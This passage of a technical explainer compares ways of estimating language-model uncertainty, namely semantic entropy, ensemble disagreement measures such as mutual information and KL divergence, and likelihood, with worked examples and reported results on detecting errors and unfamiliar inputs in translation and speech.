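| Ministral 8B | 0.783 / 0.823 | 0.681 / 0.811 | 0.551 / 0.772 |

Semantic entropy did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and about equally well in the other. Each test set had about 150 questions, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The trivia gaps for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, all above 0.2, are too large to be explained by chance.

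Part of the lead may come from the choice of baseline. Phillips and colleagues averaged the log-probability over tokens, so the table shows length-normalised likelihood. In *Why Don't You Know?*, raw sequence likelihood came close to semantic entropy on questions with one correct answer. The ratios for likelihood and semantic entropy, respectively, were 0.594 and 0.611 for Llama, 0.564 and 0.605 for Gemma, and 0.539 and 0.533 for Qwen. Aichberger and colleagues had found that the raw likelihood of the greedy output did slightly better than the sampling methods. A firm should therefore try raw likelihood on short answers before paying for ten samples.

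### When every sample repeats the error

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception, and such errors get the lowest possible semantic entropy, 0.

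*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found that all ten samples were identical for about 12 per cent of the wrong answers. The share would be higher if it included wrong answers repeated in different words. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain, so that more of its errors produce disagreement among samples.

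The more important figure for the firm is the share of answers that are wrong even though every sample agrees. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in some datasets, nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. Semantic entropy gives all unanimous answers the same score, so it cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

This also limits how low the error rate can go. If a fifth of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the error rate of released answers below 20 per cent, because the firm must release or withhold that whole group. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit with Ministral on the biomedical questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811 there, its best on that dataset, but could not bring the error rate down to 15 per cent with a useful share of answers released.

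Repeated sampling is especially poor at detecting wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, with average entropies of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. It used five samples at temperature 0.7. These settings reduce variation, so the AUROC may understate what sampling can do.

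A model's internal activations can help detect some errors that repeated sampling misses. With Qwen on trivia, Phillips and colleagues found that many answers, both right and wrong, had entropy near zero. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, using answers already marked right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy, and combining the two gave 0.910. But with Llama, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.813, and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.863.

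Ma and colleagues used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion discards the overall size of the scores, which may indicate how well training covered the subject. Among unanimous answers, using logits raised the AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67, which still leaves most of the problem unsolved. Comparing answers with those of other models provides a different check, since other models may not repeat the same error.

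### When varied answers are all correct

The opposite failure occurs when a question has many good answers. Suppose an employee asks the firm's model to name an engineer who worked on the bridge, and the records list five. If the model has learned all five names and gives each equally often, its semantic entropy is log 5, or 1.61. That is well above the 0.90 for the doubtful opening year, even though every answer is correct.

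*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is a date?", where "date" can mean a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives several sensible definitions can have the same semantic entropy as one whose varied answers include nonsense. A third model that keeps repeating one nonsensical answer appears nearly certain.

One proposed score is the share of samples that a judge accepts as adequate, whether or not the samples agree. If ten samples name five different engineers and the judge accepts all ten, the score is 1. In tests on OPT models, this score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a passage. The advantage on unambiguous questions probably came from catching confident errors.

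Even when Ilia and Aziz replaced the entailment model's groups with groups made by hand on 50 ambiguous questions, semantic entropy did worse than the new score with its automatic judge. However, the judge was a separate and newer language model, Mistral Nemo, so some of the improvement may come from the second model's knowledge rather than a better use of the first model's samples. The method also needs a suitable judge for each task.

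Multiple correct answers make semantic entropy less reliable for some models than for others. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the rejection ratio of semantic entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.484 for Gemma when questions had several correct answers, but barely changed for Qwen (0.533 to 0.530) and rose for Llama (0.611 to 0.640). The rank correlation between semantic entropy and correctness fell for all three. Extra valid answers raise the entropy of correct outputs, but entropy can still help separate correct from incorrect outputs if the model's answers vary even more when it is wrong.

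Ambiguous questions can instead produce false agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* removed essential details from its questions, leaving ones such as "When was that building constructed?" The three models asked for clarification at most 3.5 per cent of the time and usually answered one interpretation. If every sample answers the same interpretation, repeated sampling does not reveal that the user may have meant something else.

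### Why the variation is not purely data uncertainty

The bridge example counts against Ma and colleagues' description of semantic entropy as measuring only data uncertainty. The bridge opened in a single year, so the task has no data uncertainty, yet the model's answers split 6, 3 and 1. The split comes entirely from what the model failed to learn. Similarly, the OPT model in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment gave about twice as many different answers to trivia questions when it was wrong as when it was right. If variation came only from the questions, it would be a poor guide to errors on questions with one correct answer.

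The label probably comes from how ensemble methods divide uncertainty. They treat the average entropy of the members as data uncertainty and the disagreement between members as model uncertainty. A single model provides no disagreement to measure, so these methods attribute all its entropy to the data, whatever the cause.

Kuhn and colleagues treat the entropy of a model's outputs as total uncertainty, and Ciosek and colleagues say that their estimate combines both kinds of uncertainty. These descriptions are closer to the truth, but one model's entropy can be far below the total. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong year and 0.03 to one other, its entropy is only 0.13 nats, however much other fine-tuned models would disagree. Repeated sampling from one model therefore reveals missing knowledge only when that model spreads its probability over several answers.

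## How is disagreement computed when the output is many tokens long?

When one model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, another may be just as confident in a different answer. This disagreement is simple to measure between classifiers, because they all choose from the same short list of classes. It is harder to measure between models that write text, because they can give the same date in different words, or different dates in nearly the same words.

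There are two ways to compute disagreement over a long output. Shared scoring takes one output and uses the probabilities that each member assigns to that output's tokens. In the other method, each member generates its own answer, and the program compares the answers.

### Why the members need the same preceding text

Suppose one member of the firm's ensemble writes "It opened in May 1932" and another writes "The bridge opened in May 1932". Both answers give the same date, but their words differ at every position because "The bridge" is one word longer than "It" and shifts the words after it by one place.

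Comparing the members' full probability distributions at each position does not help, because each distribution depends on the text before it. After the first word, one member is predicting what follows "It" and the other what follows "The", so even two identical models would give different predictions.

Comparing members only at the first token avoids the problem because no output precedes it. The ensemble baseline in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* does this with five adapters. This works when one token settles the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It would fail in the bridge example. The years 1932, 1928 and 1941 may all begin with the token "19", so members could agree completely on the first token and still give different years.

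Shared scoring gives every member the same preceding text, so their distributions are comparable at every position. It is also faster than generating new outputs, because a member can process all the tokens of a finished output at once but must write a new output one token at a time. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) make the same point about rescoring an existing translation in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*.

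The members must also divide text into the same tokens. Members of a same-base ensemble always do, but models from different developers often don't. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between publicly available models. When it paired models with different architectures or training data, it used ones with matching vocabularies.

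Having every member score the same text has two side effects. A member that would have worded the same date differently assigns this wording a low probability, which looks like disagreement about the date. Also, once a doubtful claim is in the text, every member predicts the later tokens from it, so they may agree on whatever follows from the claim. Malinin and Gales note that token-level measures depend mostly on the input early in an output and increasingly on the preceding text later on. If the output reads "It opened in 1932, four years after work began in 1928", the members may disagree sharply at "32" and then agree on the final "28", because the earlier words imply it.

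### The spread of the members' likelihoods

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the likelihoods that M members give to one output y:

√[ (1/M) × Σ (P_m(y | x) − P̄(y | x))² ], where P̄(y | x) is the average of the members' likelihoods

If five members give "1932" likelihoods of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.43. If all five give it 0.2, the standard deviation is 0, the same as if all five had given it 0.97. A likelihood of 0.2 from every member is a good reason to doubt the answer, but the standard deviation measures only the differences between members.

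Fomicheva and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They scored each translation from a single model 30 times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. This technique, called dropout, is a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. Across six language pairs, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.49 for the mean of the 30 scores but only 0.28 for their variance. The researchers attribute the gap to the fact that variance ignores the probability itself. A firm that uses the standard deviation should therefore also look at the average likelihood.

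The standard deviation also misses differences in the rest of the distribution. Suppose two members both give 1932 a probability of 0.2, but one gives the remaining 0.8 to 1928 and the other gives it to 1941. The standard deviation for "1932" is 0, even though the most probable year differs between the two members.

Another problem is that long outputs have very small likelihoods, so the standard deviation is small even when the models disagree. For example, likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by a factor of ten, but their standard deviation is only 0.00045. The standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 1.15. Malinin and Gales tested the variance with and without logarithms, and with and without length normalisation, because earlier papers had been inconsistent about both.

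### Mutual information at a single token

Mutual information avoids the second of these faults by comparing the members' whole distributions. At one position in the text, let p_m be member m's distribution over the next token, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the usual estimate of data uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference:

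mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

If all the members have the same distribution, averaging changes nothing and the difference is 0. If they favour different tokens, the averaged distribution spreads probability more widely, so its entropy is higher than the members' average entropy.

Suppose the output so far is "19" and the next token is either "32" or "34". If two members both give the tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty and the mean member entropy are both 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0. If one member gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is still 0.69. But each member's entropy is only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases.

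In the example where two members both gave 1932 a probability of 0.2, one favoured 1928 and the other favoured 1941. The mutual information is 0.55, so it shows the disagreement that the standard deviation did not.

Two related measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v

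The divergence is 0 when p and q are the same, and swapping them usually changes its value. Mutual information is itself an average of KL divergences, so all three measures can be written in the same form:

- mutual information: the average of KL(p_m ‖ p̄) over the members
- expected pairwise KL divergence: the average of KL(p_i ‖ p_j) over all ordered pairs of members
- reverse mutual information: the average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_m) over the members

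Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information and showed that it equals the pairwise divergence minus the mutual information. These are the values for two members choosing between "32" and "34":

| The members' probabilities | Total uncertainty | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
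| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.879 | 0.511 |
| (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 3.446 | 2.761 |

Mutual information cannot exceed log M, where M is the number of members. This limit is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. The other two measures have no upper limit, so a single member that gives almost no probability to a token the others favour can dominate the result.

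The pairwise figure depends on whether a member can be paired with itself. Malinin and Gales draw the two members independently, so it can. In the second row, two of the four ordered pairs are self-pairs with a divergence of 0, and the other two have a divergence of 1.76, so the average is 0.88. A program that leaves out the self-pairs would report 1.76 for the same members.

Leaving them out multiplies the score by M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply mutual information by the same factor to compare ensembles of different sizes, but for mutual information the correction is only approximate and works best when the members' predictions are close.

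They prefer a fourth measure, which combines the members differently. It averages their log-probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, a method they call geometric pooling. For two members with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), ordinary averaging gives (0.70, 0.30) and geometric pooling gives (0.75, 0.25). The disagreement is the average KL divergence from the pooled distribution to each member.

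This measure equals how much lower the pooled prediction's loss is than the members' average loss, where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. In the second row of the table, if "32" is correct, the members' losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The pooled prediction's loss is 0.69, which is 0.51 lower. The difference is the same if "34" is correct, so a program can calculate it without knowing the answer.

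None of these measures detects uncertainty that all the members share. In the first row of the table, the formula counts all 0.69 nats as data uncertainty, even if both members are only guessing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object for this reason to treating mutual information as a complete measure of model uncertainty.

### Two ways to average a whole output

To apply these measures to a longer output, the program needs the ensemble's probability for the whole text. It can multiply each member's token probabilities and then average the products, or average the token probabilities at each position and then multiply the averages:

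whole-output averaging: (1/M) × Σ_m [ P_m(y₁) × P_m(y₂ | y₁) × … ]

token-by-token averaging: [ (1/M) × Σ_m P_m(y₁) ] × [ (1/M) × Σ_m P_m(y₂ | y₁) ] × …

The results can be very different. Suppose the firm asks for the month and year of the opening, each of which is one token. Member A gives "May" a probability of 0.9 and "June" 0.1. For the year, it gives "1932" 0.9 and "1934" 0.1, regardless of the month. Member B's probabilities are reversed for both tokens.

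| Output | Member A | Member B | Whole-output averaging | Token-by-token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1932 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| May 1934 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| June 1932 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| June 1934 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Whole-output averaging is equivalent to picking a member at random and generating the entire answer with it. If the answer starts with "May", member A is nine times as likely as member B to have been picked, so the probability that "1932" comes next rises to 0.82. Token-by-token averaging weights the members equally at every step, so "May 1934" has a probability of 0.25, although each member assigns it only 0.09.

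The choice of averaging method also changes the measured disagreement. With whole-output averaging, the mutual information over the four possible answers is 0.51 nats. With token-by-token averaging, each position contributes 0.37 nats, for a total of 0.74. This total exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), the maximum for two members, so it cannot be the mutual information of the whole output.

Malinin and Gales therefore say that only whole-output averaging fully fits the definitions. But token-by-token averaging is a natural way to generate text with an ensemble, because decoding also proceeds one token at a time, and it gave them slightly better translations. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that token-by-token averaging is impossible with commercial services that do not return token probabilities.

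### Estimating disagreement from a few outputs

The month-and-year example has only four possible outputs, so every sum is easy to calculate. Malinin and Gales's translation models have a 40,000-token vocabulary, which allows about 10⁹² possible outputs of 20 tokens, so any practical measure has to be an estimate.

A whole-output estimate of mutual information picks a member at random, draws an output y from it and calculates

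log [ P_m(y | x) / P̄(y | x) ]

The average over many draws approaches the true value, but individual draws can be far from it. In the earlier example, with members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the drawn token is the one its member favours nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Otherwise it is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The average is the correct 0.37, but no single draw gives that value, and some draws give a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot fall below 0.

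The chain rule gives a steadier estimate. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole outputs equals the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions. The program still samples an output to supply the preceding text, but at each position it calculates the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary. In the one-token example, this gives 0.37 every time.

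Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proved that this method's estimate of the divergence between two models is correct on average and never has higher variance than the whole-output estimate. It needs no extra model runs, because the models already compute the full token distributions. In tests comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they tried. They also tested a popular alternative that avoids negative values, but found its variance could grow without limit.

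The estimate also depends on whether outputs are sampled from the ensemble as a whole or from each member separately. Exact estimates of mutual information and pairwise divergence need samples from each member, which requires extra decoding. Malinin and Gales wanted to use the outputs that the ensemble had already generated jointly. Applying the chain rule for either measure to those outputs gives a usable score, but the score doesn't approach the true value as the number of outputs grows.

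Reverse mutual information does not have this problem, because its definition averages over the ensemble's own outputs. For one output, the whole-output estimate is

log P̄(y | x) − (1/M) × Σ log P_m(y | x)

For "May 1932" with whole-output averaging, the disagreement is log 0.41 − (log 0.81 + log 0.01)/2, or 1.52. The calculation needs only each member's likelihood for the output, and the result is never negative.

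However, it shares a weakness with the standard deviation when used on a single output. If two members give the output the same likelihood but prefer different alternatives, the score is 0. The chain-rule version detects the difference because it also includes the alternative tokens.

Total uncertainty can also be estimated in both ways. The whole-output estimate is the negative log-likelihood of the output, and the chain-rule estimate is the sum of its token entropies. Both use the same formulas as for a single model, but with the ensemble's averaged probabilities.

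Malinin and Gales took their outputs from beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search returns each candidate once, however probable it is, so they weighted each by its likelihood raised to the power 1/T. A higher T gives less likely candidates more influence on the score. For two candidates with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20 when T is 1, but 0.53 and 0.47 when T is 10.

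### Adjusting for length

All these estimates add up contributions from every token, so they have the same bias against long outputs as sequence likelihood. Malinin and Gales divided all their main measures by the number of tokens and found that this helped in nearly every test.

As with likelihood, normalising by length can hide disagreement on the one token that matters. If the members disagree only on the year in a 100-token answer, a mutual information of 0.37 at that token averages to 0.0037 over the whole answer. Malinin and Gales suspect a similar effect in their one exception, where an English-to-German system was given French sentences. The ensemble mostly copied the French with confidence, and normalising may have hidden the members' disagreement on a few tokens.

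*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) averages mutual information over only the 7 per cent of positions where it is highest. For the 100-token answer, that means averaging seven positions, which gives a score of at least 0.053. The paper's ensemble is five LoRA adapters on Qwen3 8B. The adapters take turns writing candidate solutions to mathematical problems, and all five score every candidate. Much of the text is code, where the adapters agree trivially on brackets and indentation.

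They use the score to steer a search towards unfamiliar solutions, not to catch errors. They describe the 7 per cent as a rough choice based on earlier work. The firm would have to find a suitable share for its own answers.

### Comparing separately written answers

When each member writes its own answer, the program can compute disagreement even if the members' vocabularies differ and their token probabilities are unavailable. The simplest measure is one minus the vote share, which is the fraction of members that give the most common answer. If five members answer 1932, 1932, 1928, 1941 and 1932, the vote share is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4.

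The vote share doesn't depend on how the minority splits, so it is still 0.6 if the other two members both answer 1928. Semantic entropy across members does depend on this. It treats the members' answers like samples from one model and groups them by meaning, giving 0.95 nats for a split of 3, 1 and 1, and 0.67 for a split of 3 and 2. But five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, so many questions will have tied scores.

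Taparia and colleagues reduce the ties by weighting each answer by its likelihood. Suppose the three members that answer 1932 each give their answer a probability of 0.9, and the other two give theirs 0.3. The weighted shares are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and the entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.60. It is sensible to give less weight to low-probability answers, but this method also gives less weight to a member that writes a full sentence, even if it assigns the year a high probability, because longer outputs have lower likelihoods.

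Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, draw several answers from each model instead of one. They estimate each model's distribution over meanings, average the distributions and take the entropy of the result. This entropy has two parts:

ensemble semantic entropy = average semantic entropy of the models + disagreement between them

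The disagreement term is again mutual information, calculated over meanings instead of tokens. The answers are computer programs, and two programs count as having the same meaning if they give the same results on a set of test inputs.

In one of their examples, Qwen3 8B wrote three programs that all behaved in the same wrong way, so its own semantic entropy was 0. GLM4 9B, a model from a different developer, made a different error. If all of GLM's programs also behave alike, each behaviour has a probability of 0.5 when averaged over the two models. The ensemble's entropy is then 0.69, all of it from the disagreement term.

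Two translations of a sentence rarely match exactly, so researchers have compared them by word overlap. Malinin and Gales describe a measure called cross-BLEU, which uses BLEU, an overlap score from 0 to 100. Cross-BLEU averages (100 − BLEU)² over all pairs of ensemble members, so a pair with a BLEU score of 70 contributes 900. Malinin and Gales expect it to be biased against long translations, which offer more chances for the wording to differ.

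### Keeping sampling noise out of the comparison

Random decoding can make identical models appear to disagree. Suppose all five members give 1932 a probability of 0.6 and 1934 a probability of 0.4. If each samples one answer from this distribution, the chance that all five match is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9 per cent, so the program reports a disagreement the other 91 per cent of the time.

Greedy decoding removes this noise, because all five members then answer 1932. Taparia and colleagues use it for their adapters so that any difference must come from the models, not the sampling.

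But greedy answers record only each member's first choice. If one member gives 1932 a probability of 0.51, another gives it 0.49, and both put the rest on 1934, their answers differ even though their mutual information is only 0.0002. This can easily happen when both years are correct and the members have learned a nearly even split. Conversely, members that give 1932 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 write the same answer, although their mutual information is 0.12.

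The alternative is to draw several random answers from each model and subtract the variation within a model from the variation between models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with text alone. They use five models of similar size from different developers and measure the uncertainty of one of them, the reference model:

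disagreement = average dissimilarity between its answers and the other models' answers − average dissimilarity among its own answers

In the simplest case, the dissimilarity is 0 for answers with the same meaning and 1 otherwise. If two models each answer 1932 with probability 0.6 and 1934 with probability 0.4, their answers differ 48 per cent of the time, and so do two samples from either model. The disagreement is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as it should be for identical distributions. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1 for one model and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, the disagreement is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

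The result can be negative, because the formula subtracts only the reference model's internal variation. If the reference model's probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and the other model's are (0.9, 0.1), the disagreement is 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06. Subtracting the average of both models' internal variation instead gives 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09.

Hamidieh and colleagues' main score adds the reference model's own variation back in, which makes it the average dissimilarity between models. The score includes sampling variation because it is meant to measure total uncertainty.

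Subtraction works only if the estimate of each model's own variation is accurate. With one random answer per model, that estimate is always 0, so all the sampling noise counts as disagreement. More samples help, but Hamidieh and colleagues' formula also compares each answer with itself, which always gives a perfect match. With two samples per model, half of the comparisons within a model are self-comparisons, so the two identical models with (0.6, 0.4) would have an average disagreement of 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 instead of 0. With ten samples, the error falls to about 0.05, and leaving out the self-comparisons removes it.

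## Does disagreement find errors and unfamiliar inputs better than likelihood?

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensemble disagreement with likelihood on a synthetic character-string task, arithmetic in ordinary language and question answering, using inputs that grew steadily less like the training data. Accounting for the ensemble's disagreement gave better uncertainty estimates than a single model's likelihood alone.

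Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) note in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that this experiment adjusted every weight in every member. Storing a full copy of the model for each member limited the experiment to small models such as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

The result favours disagreement, but comparing several models with one changes both the number of models and the formula. In the earlier example, where five ensemble members disagreed about 1932, a firm with only the first model would see a likelihood of 0.97 and release the answer. With all five, it would see an average likelihood of 0.60, which is low enough to cast doubt on the answer without any measure of disagreement. To test whether the disagreement formula itself helps, an experiment also has to score outputs by the ensemble's average likelihood.

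Malinin and Gales include that score in their translation and speech experiments. They report how well single models translate and transcribe, but not how well a single model's likelihood finds errors or unfamiliar inputs. Their detection results therefore compare total uncertainty, which they compute from an ensemble's averaged prediction, with disagreement between the members of the same ensemble.

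### Finding errors in translations and transcripts

The ten English–German models learned from 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the ten English–French models from 40.8 million. The six speech models learned from 960 hours of people reading books aloud. None of these models shared a pretrained base.

To test error detection, Malinin and Gales replaced outputs with correct references, starting with the most uncertain. They measured how quickly the average quality improved and summarised the result as a prediction rejection ratio. In the table below, "written tokens" scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the output, while "all tokens" scores also use those of the alternatives at each position.

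| Test | Total uncertainty, written tokens | Total uncertainty, all tokens | Mutual information, all tokens | Reverse mutual information, written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 0.659 | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.674 | 0.648 |
| Recorded meetings | 0.668 | 0.572 | 0.542 | 0.635 |
| English–German news | 0.458 | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
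| English–French news | 0.390 | 0.259 | 0.298 | 0.324 |

Total uncertainty computed from the output tokens did best in every test. This score is the negative of the output's length-normalised likelihood under the ensemble's averaged prediction. On English–German translation it scored 0.458, compared with 0.289 for the best measure of disagreement.

Most of total uncertainty's lead over mutual information comes from scoring only the written tokens. When both scores include the alternative tokens, total uncertainty and mutual information are almost level on English–German (0.281 and 0.273), and mutual information is ahead on English–French. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy reflects the chance of an error at a given position, whereas the probability of the written token reflects the chance that this particular token is wrong. A translator can often choose among several good words, so including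 the alternatives adds variation unrelated to whether the chosen word is wrong. Speech has only one correct transcript, and the gap between total uncertainty with and without the alternatives is smaller there.

The ratios for translation are low partly because Malinin and Gales judged each translation by its word overlap with one reference. A good translation in different words therefore counts as a poor one, and an uncertainty measure is penalized for correctly giving it a low score.

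Disagreement came closer to matching total uncertainty when the text was less familiar. Malinin and Gales compared results on news with results on summaries of medical texts. They measured disagreement by reverse mutual information and calculated both measures from written tokens. For English–German, total uncertainty's lead over disagreement fell from 0.162 on news to 0.066 on medical text. For English–French, it fell from 0.064 to 0.002. This fits the result of Sun and colleagues, although two language pairs and one medical test set are weak evidence for a trend.

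Malinin and Gales also tried to find individual wrong words in speech transcripts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing equals the share of wrong tokens. On clear speech, where 3.8 per cent of tokens were wrong, the probability of the written token scored 0.363 and mutual information scored 0.327. On recorded meetings, where 41.2 per cent were wrong, they scored 0.746 and 0.718. Both signals could therefore help a person decide which words to check, though likelihood did slightly better. They left translation out of this test because a correct word in an unexpected place would count as an error.

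### Unfamiliar inputs and confident copying

The ranking changes when the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, whether or not the output is correct. For the English–German system, Malinin and Gales used English news sentences as the familiar inputs and compared them with transcripts of spoken English, news sentences with shuffled tokens, and sentences in French and German.

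| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information | Overlap between members' own translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| Shuffled English | 0.827 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 | 0.468 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 | 0.361 |

The first two scores use the written tokens of the ensemble's five best candidate translations. The last is cross-BLEU.

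Total uncertainty did worse than guessing at detecting French and German inputs. Malinin and Gales inspected the outputs and found that the ensemble was copying the foreign sentences with high confidence. Once a model has begun to copy, the next token is easy to predict because it is already in the input. Translating an English sentence requires choosing between words, so total uncertainty was lower for copied German than for a proper translation.

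Reversing the score would not fix this. It would flag the copied sentences, which have low uncertainty, but miss the shuffled ones, which have high uncertainty.

A second experiment supports copying as the cause. Malinin and Gales had the English–German models score fixed outputs instead of generating their own. When German inputs were paired with their English translations, total uncertainty separated these pairs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.989. When the German inputs were paired with copies of themselves, the AUROC fell to 0.113, meaning the models were usually less uncertain about the copies than about ordinary pairs. The input was German in both cases, so the confidence came from the copying.

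Copying can make disagreement a weaker signal too. On the forced German copies, reverse mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.410 when computed from the written tokens, and 0.671 when the alternative tokens were included. The members all gave the copied words high probability, but their probabilities for the alternatives differed more. In the ordinary test, using five candidate translations instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.892, probably because the other candidates were less complete copies.

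In the English–French system, reverse mutual information had an AUROC of 0.948 for French input. For German, a language the system had never been trained to read or write, reverse mutual information reached only 0.678, and total uncertainty fell to 0.145. Malinin and Gales suggest that the system copied German input so heavily that even the measures of disagreement were affected, and they conclude that developers need to eliminate the copying. A firm could also detect copying by checking how much of the output repeats the input.

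The choice of disagreement measure matters. Cross-BLEU compares the members' outputs, so it finds no disagreement if every member copies the same German sentence. The variance of the members' length-normalised likelihoods, a very simple measure, did far better on the same German sentences, with an AUROC of 0.900.

*probly* (2026), which presents a software library for estimating uncertainty, reports a similar problem in an ensemble of image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The members usually agreed on the most likely class for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a measure that counts disagreement only when the top classes differ barely separated the two groups. Measures that compare the members' probabilities for every class did better.

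On speech, the choice between the signals hardly mattered. For recorded meetings, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.979 and reverse mutual information 0.974, and both detected French speech almost perfectly. Malinin and Gales point out that audio carries information about the speaker, the background noise and the recording conditions, which text lacks. A speech recogniser also cannot copy its input to its output. The firm's model reads and writes text, so the translation results are more relevant to it.

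### Why errors and unfamiliar inputs favour different signals

Unlike disagreement, total uncertainty includes the ambiguity of an input. In the third of three example inputs to a two-member ensemble, an employee pastes in a line of sensor codes, and both members mostly copy it.

| Input | First member's probabilities | Second member's probabilities | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
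| Clear record of the year | 0.97, 0.03, 0 | 0.97, 0.03, 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Faint scan that could read 1932 or 1934 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sensor codes | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.95, 0, 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.035 |

If the two readings of the faint scan are equally likely to be right, the ensemble will be wrong about half the time. Ranking answers by total uncertainty puts this one first for checking. Mutual information gives it the same score as the clear record, because the members all assign the same probabilities.

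Total uncertainty is less useful for finding unfamiliar inputs because it also includes ambiguity. It ranks the faint scan above the sensor codes, even though the firm used documents like the scan for training. Mutual information ranks the sensor codes first because the members differ only on that input.

Alternative outputs also help more in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in detecting errors. Error detection concerns one particular output, and Malinin and Gales found that including other candidates in the score either made little difference or made it worse. When the input is unfamiliar, any candidate may reveal that the ensemble's members respond to it differently. Giving less likely candidates more weight improved detection of unfamiliar text but harmed error detection.

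A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is not evidence that disagreement finds wrong answers, because a system trained on written English may translate spoken English correctly and still mistranslate a familiar news sentence. A firm that mainly wants to withhold wrong answers should start with the ensemble's averaged likelihood. Disagreement is more useful as a second check, for inputs where the likelihood may be misleading.

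### Would one larger model do as well?

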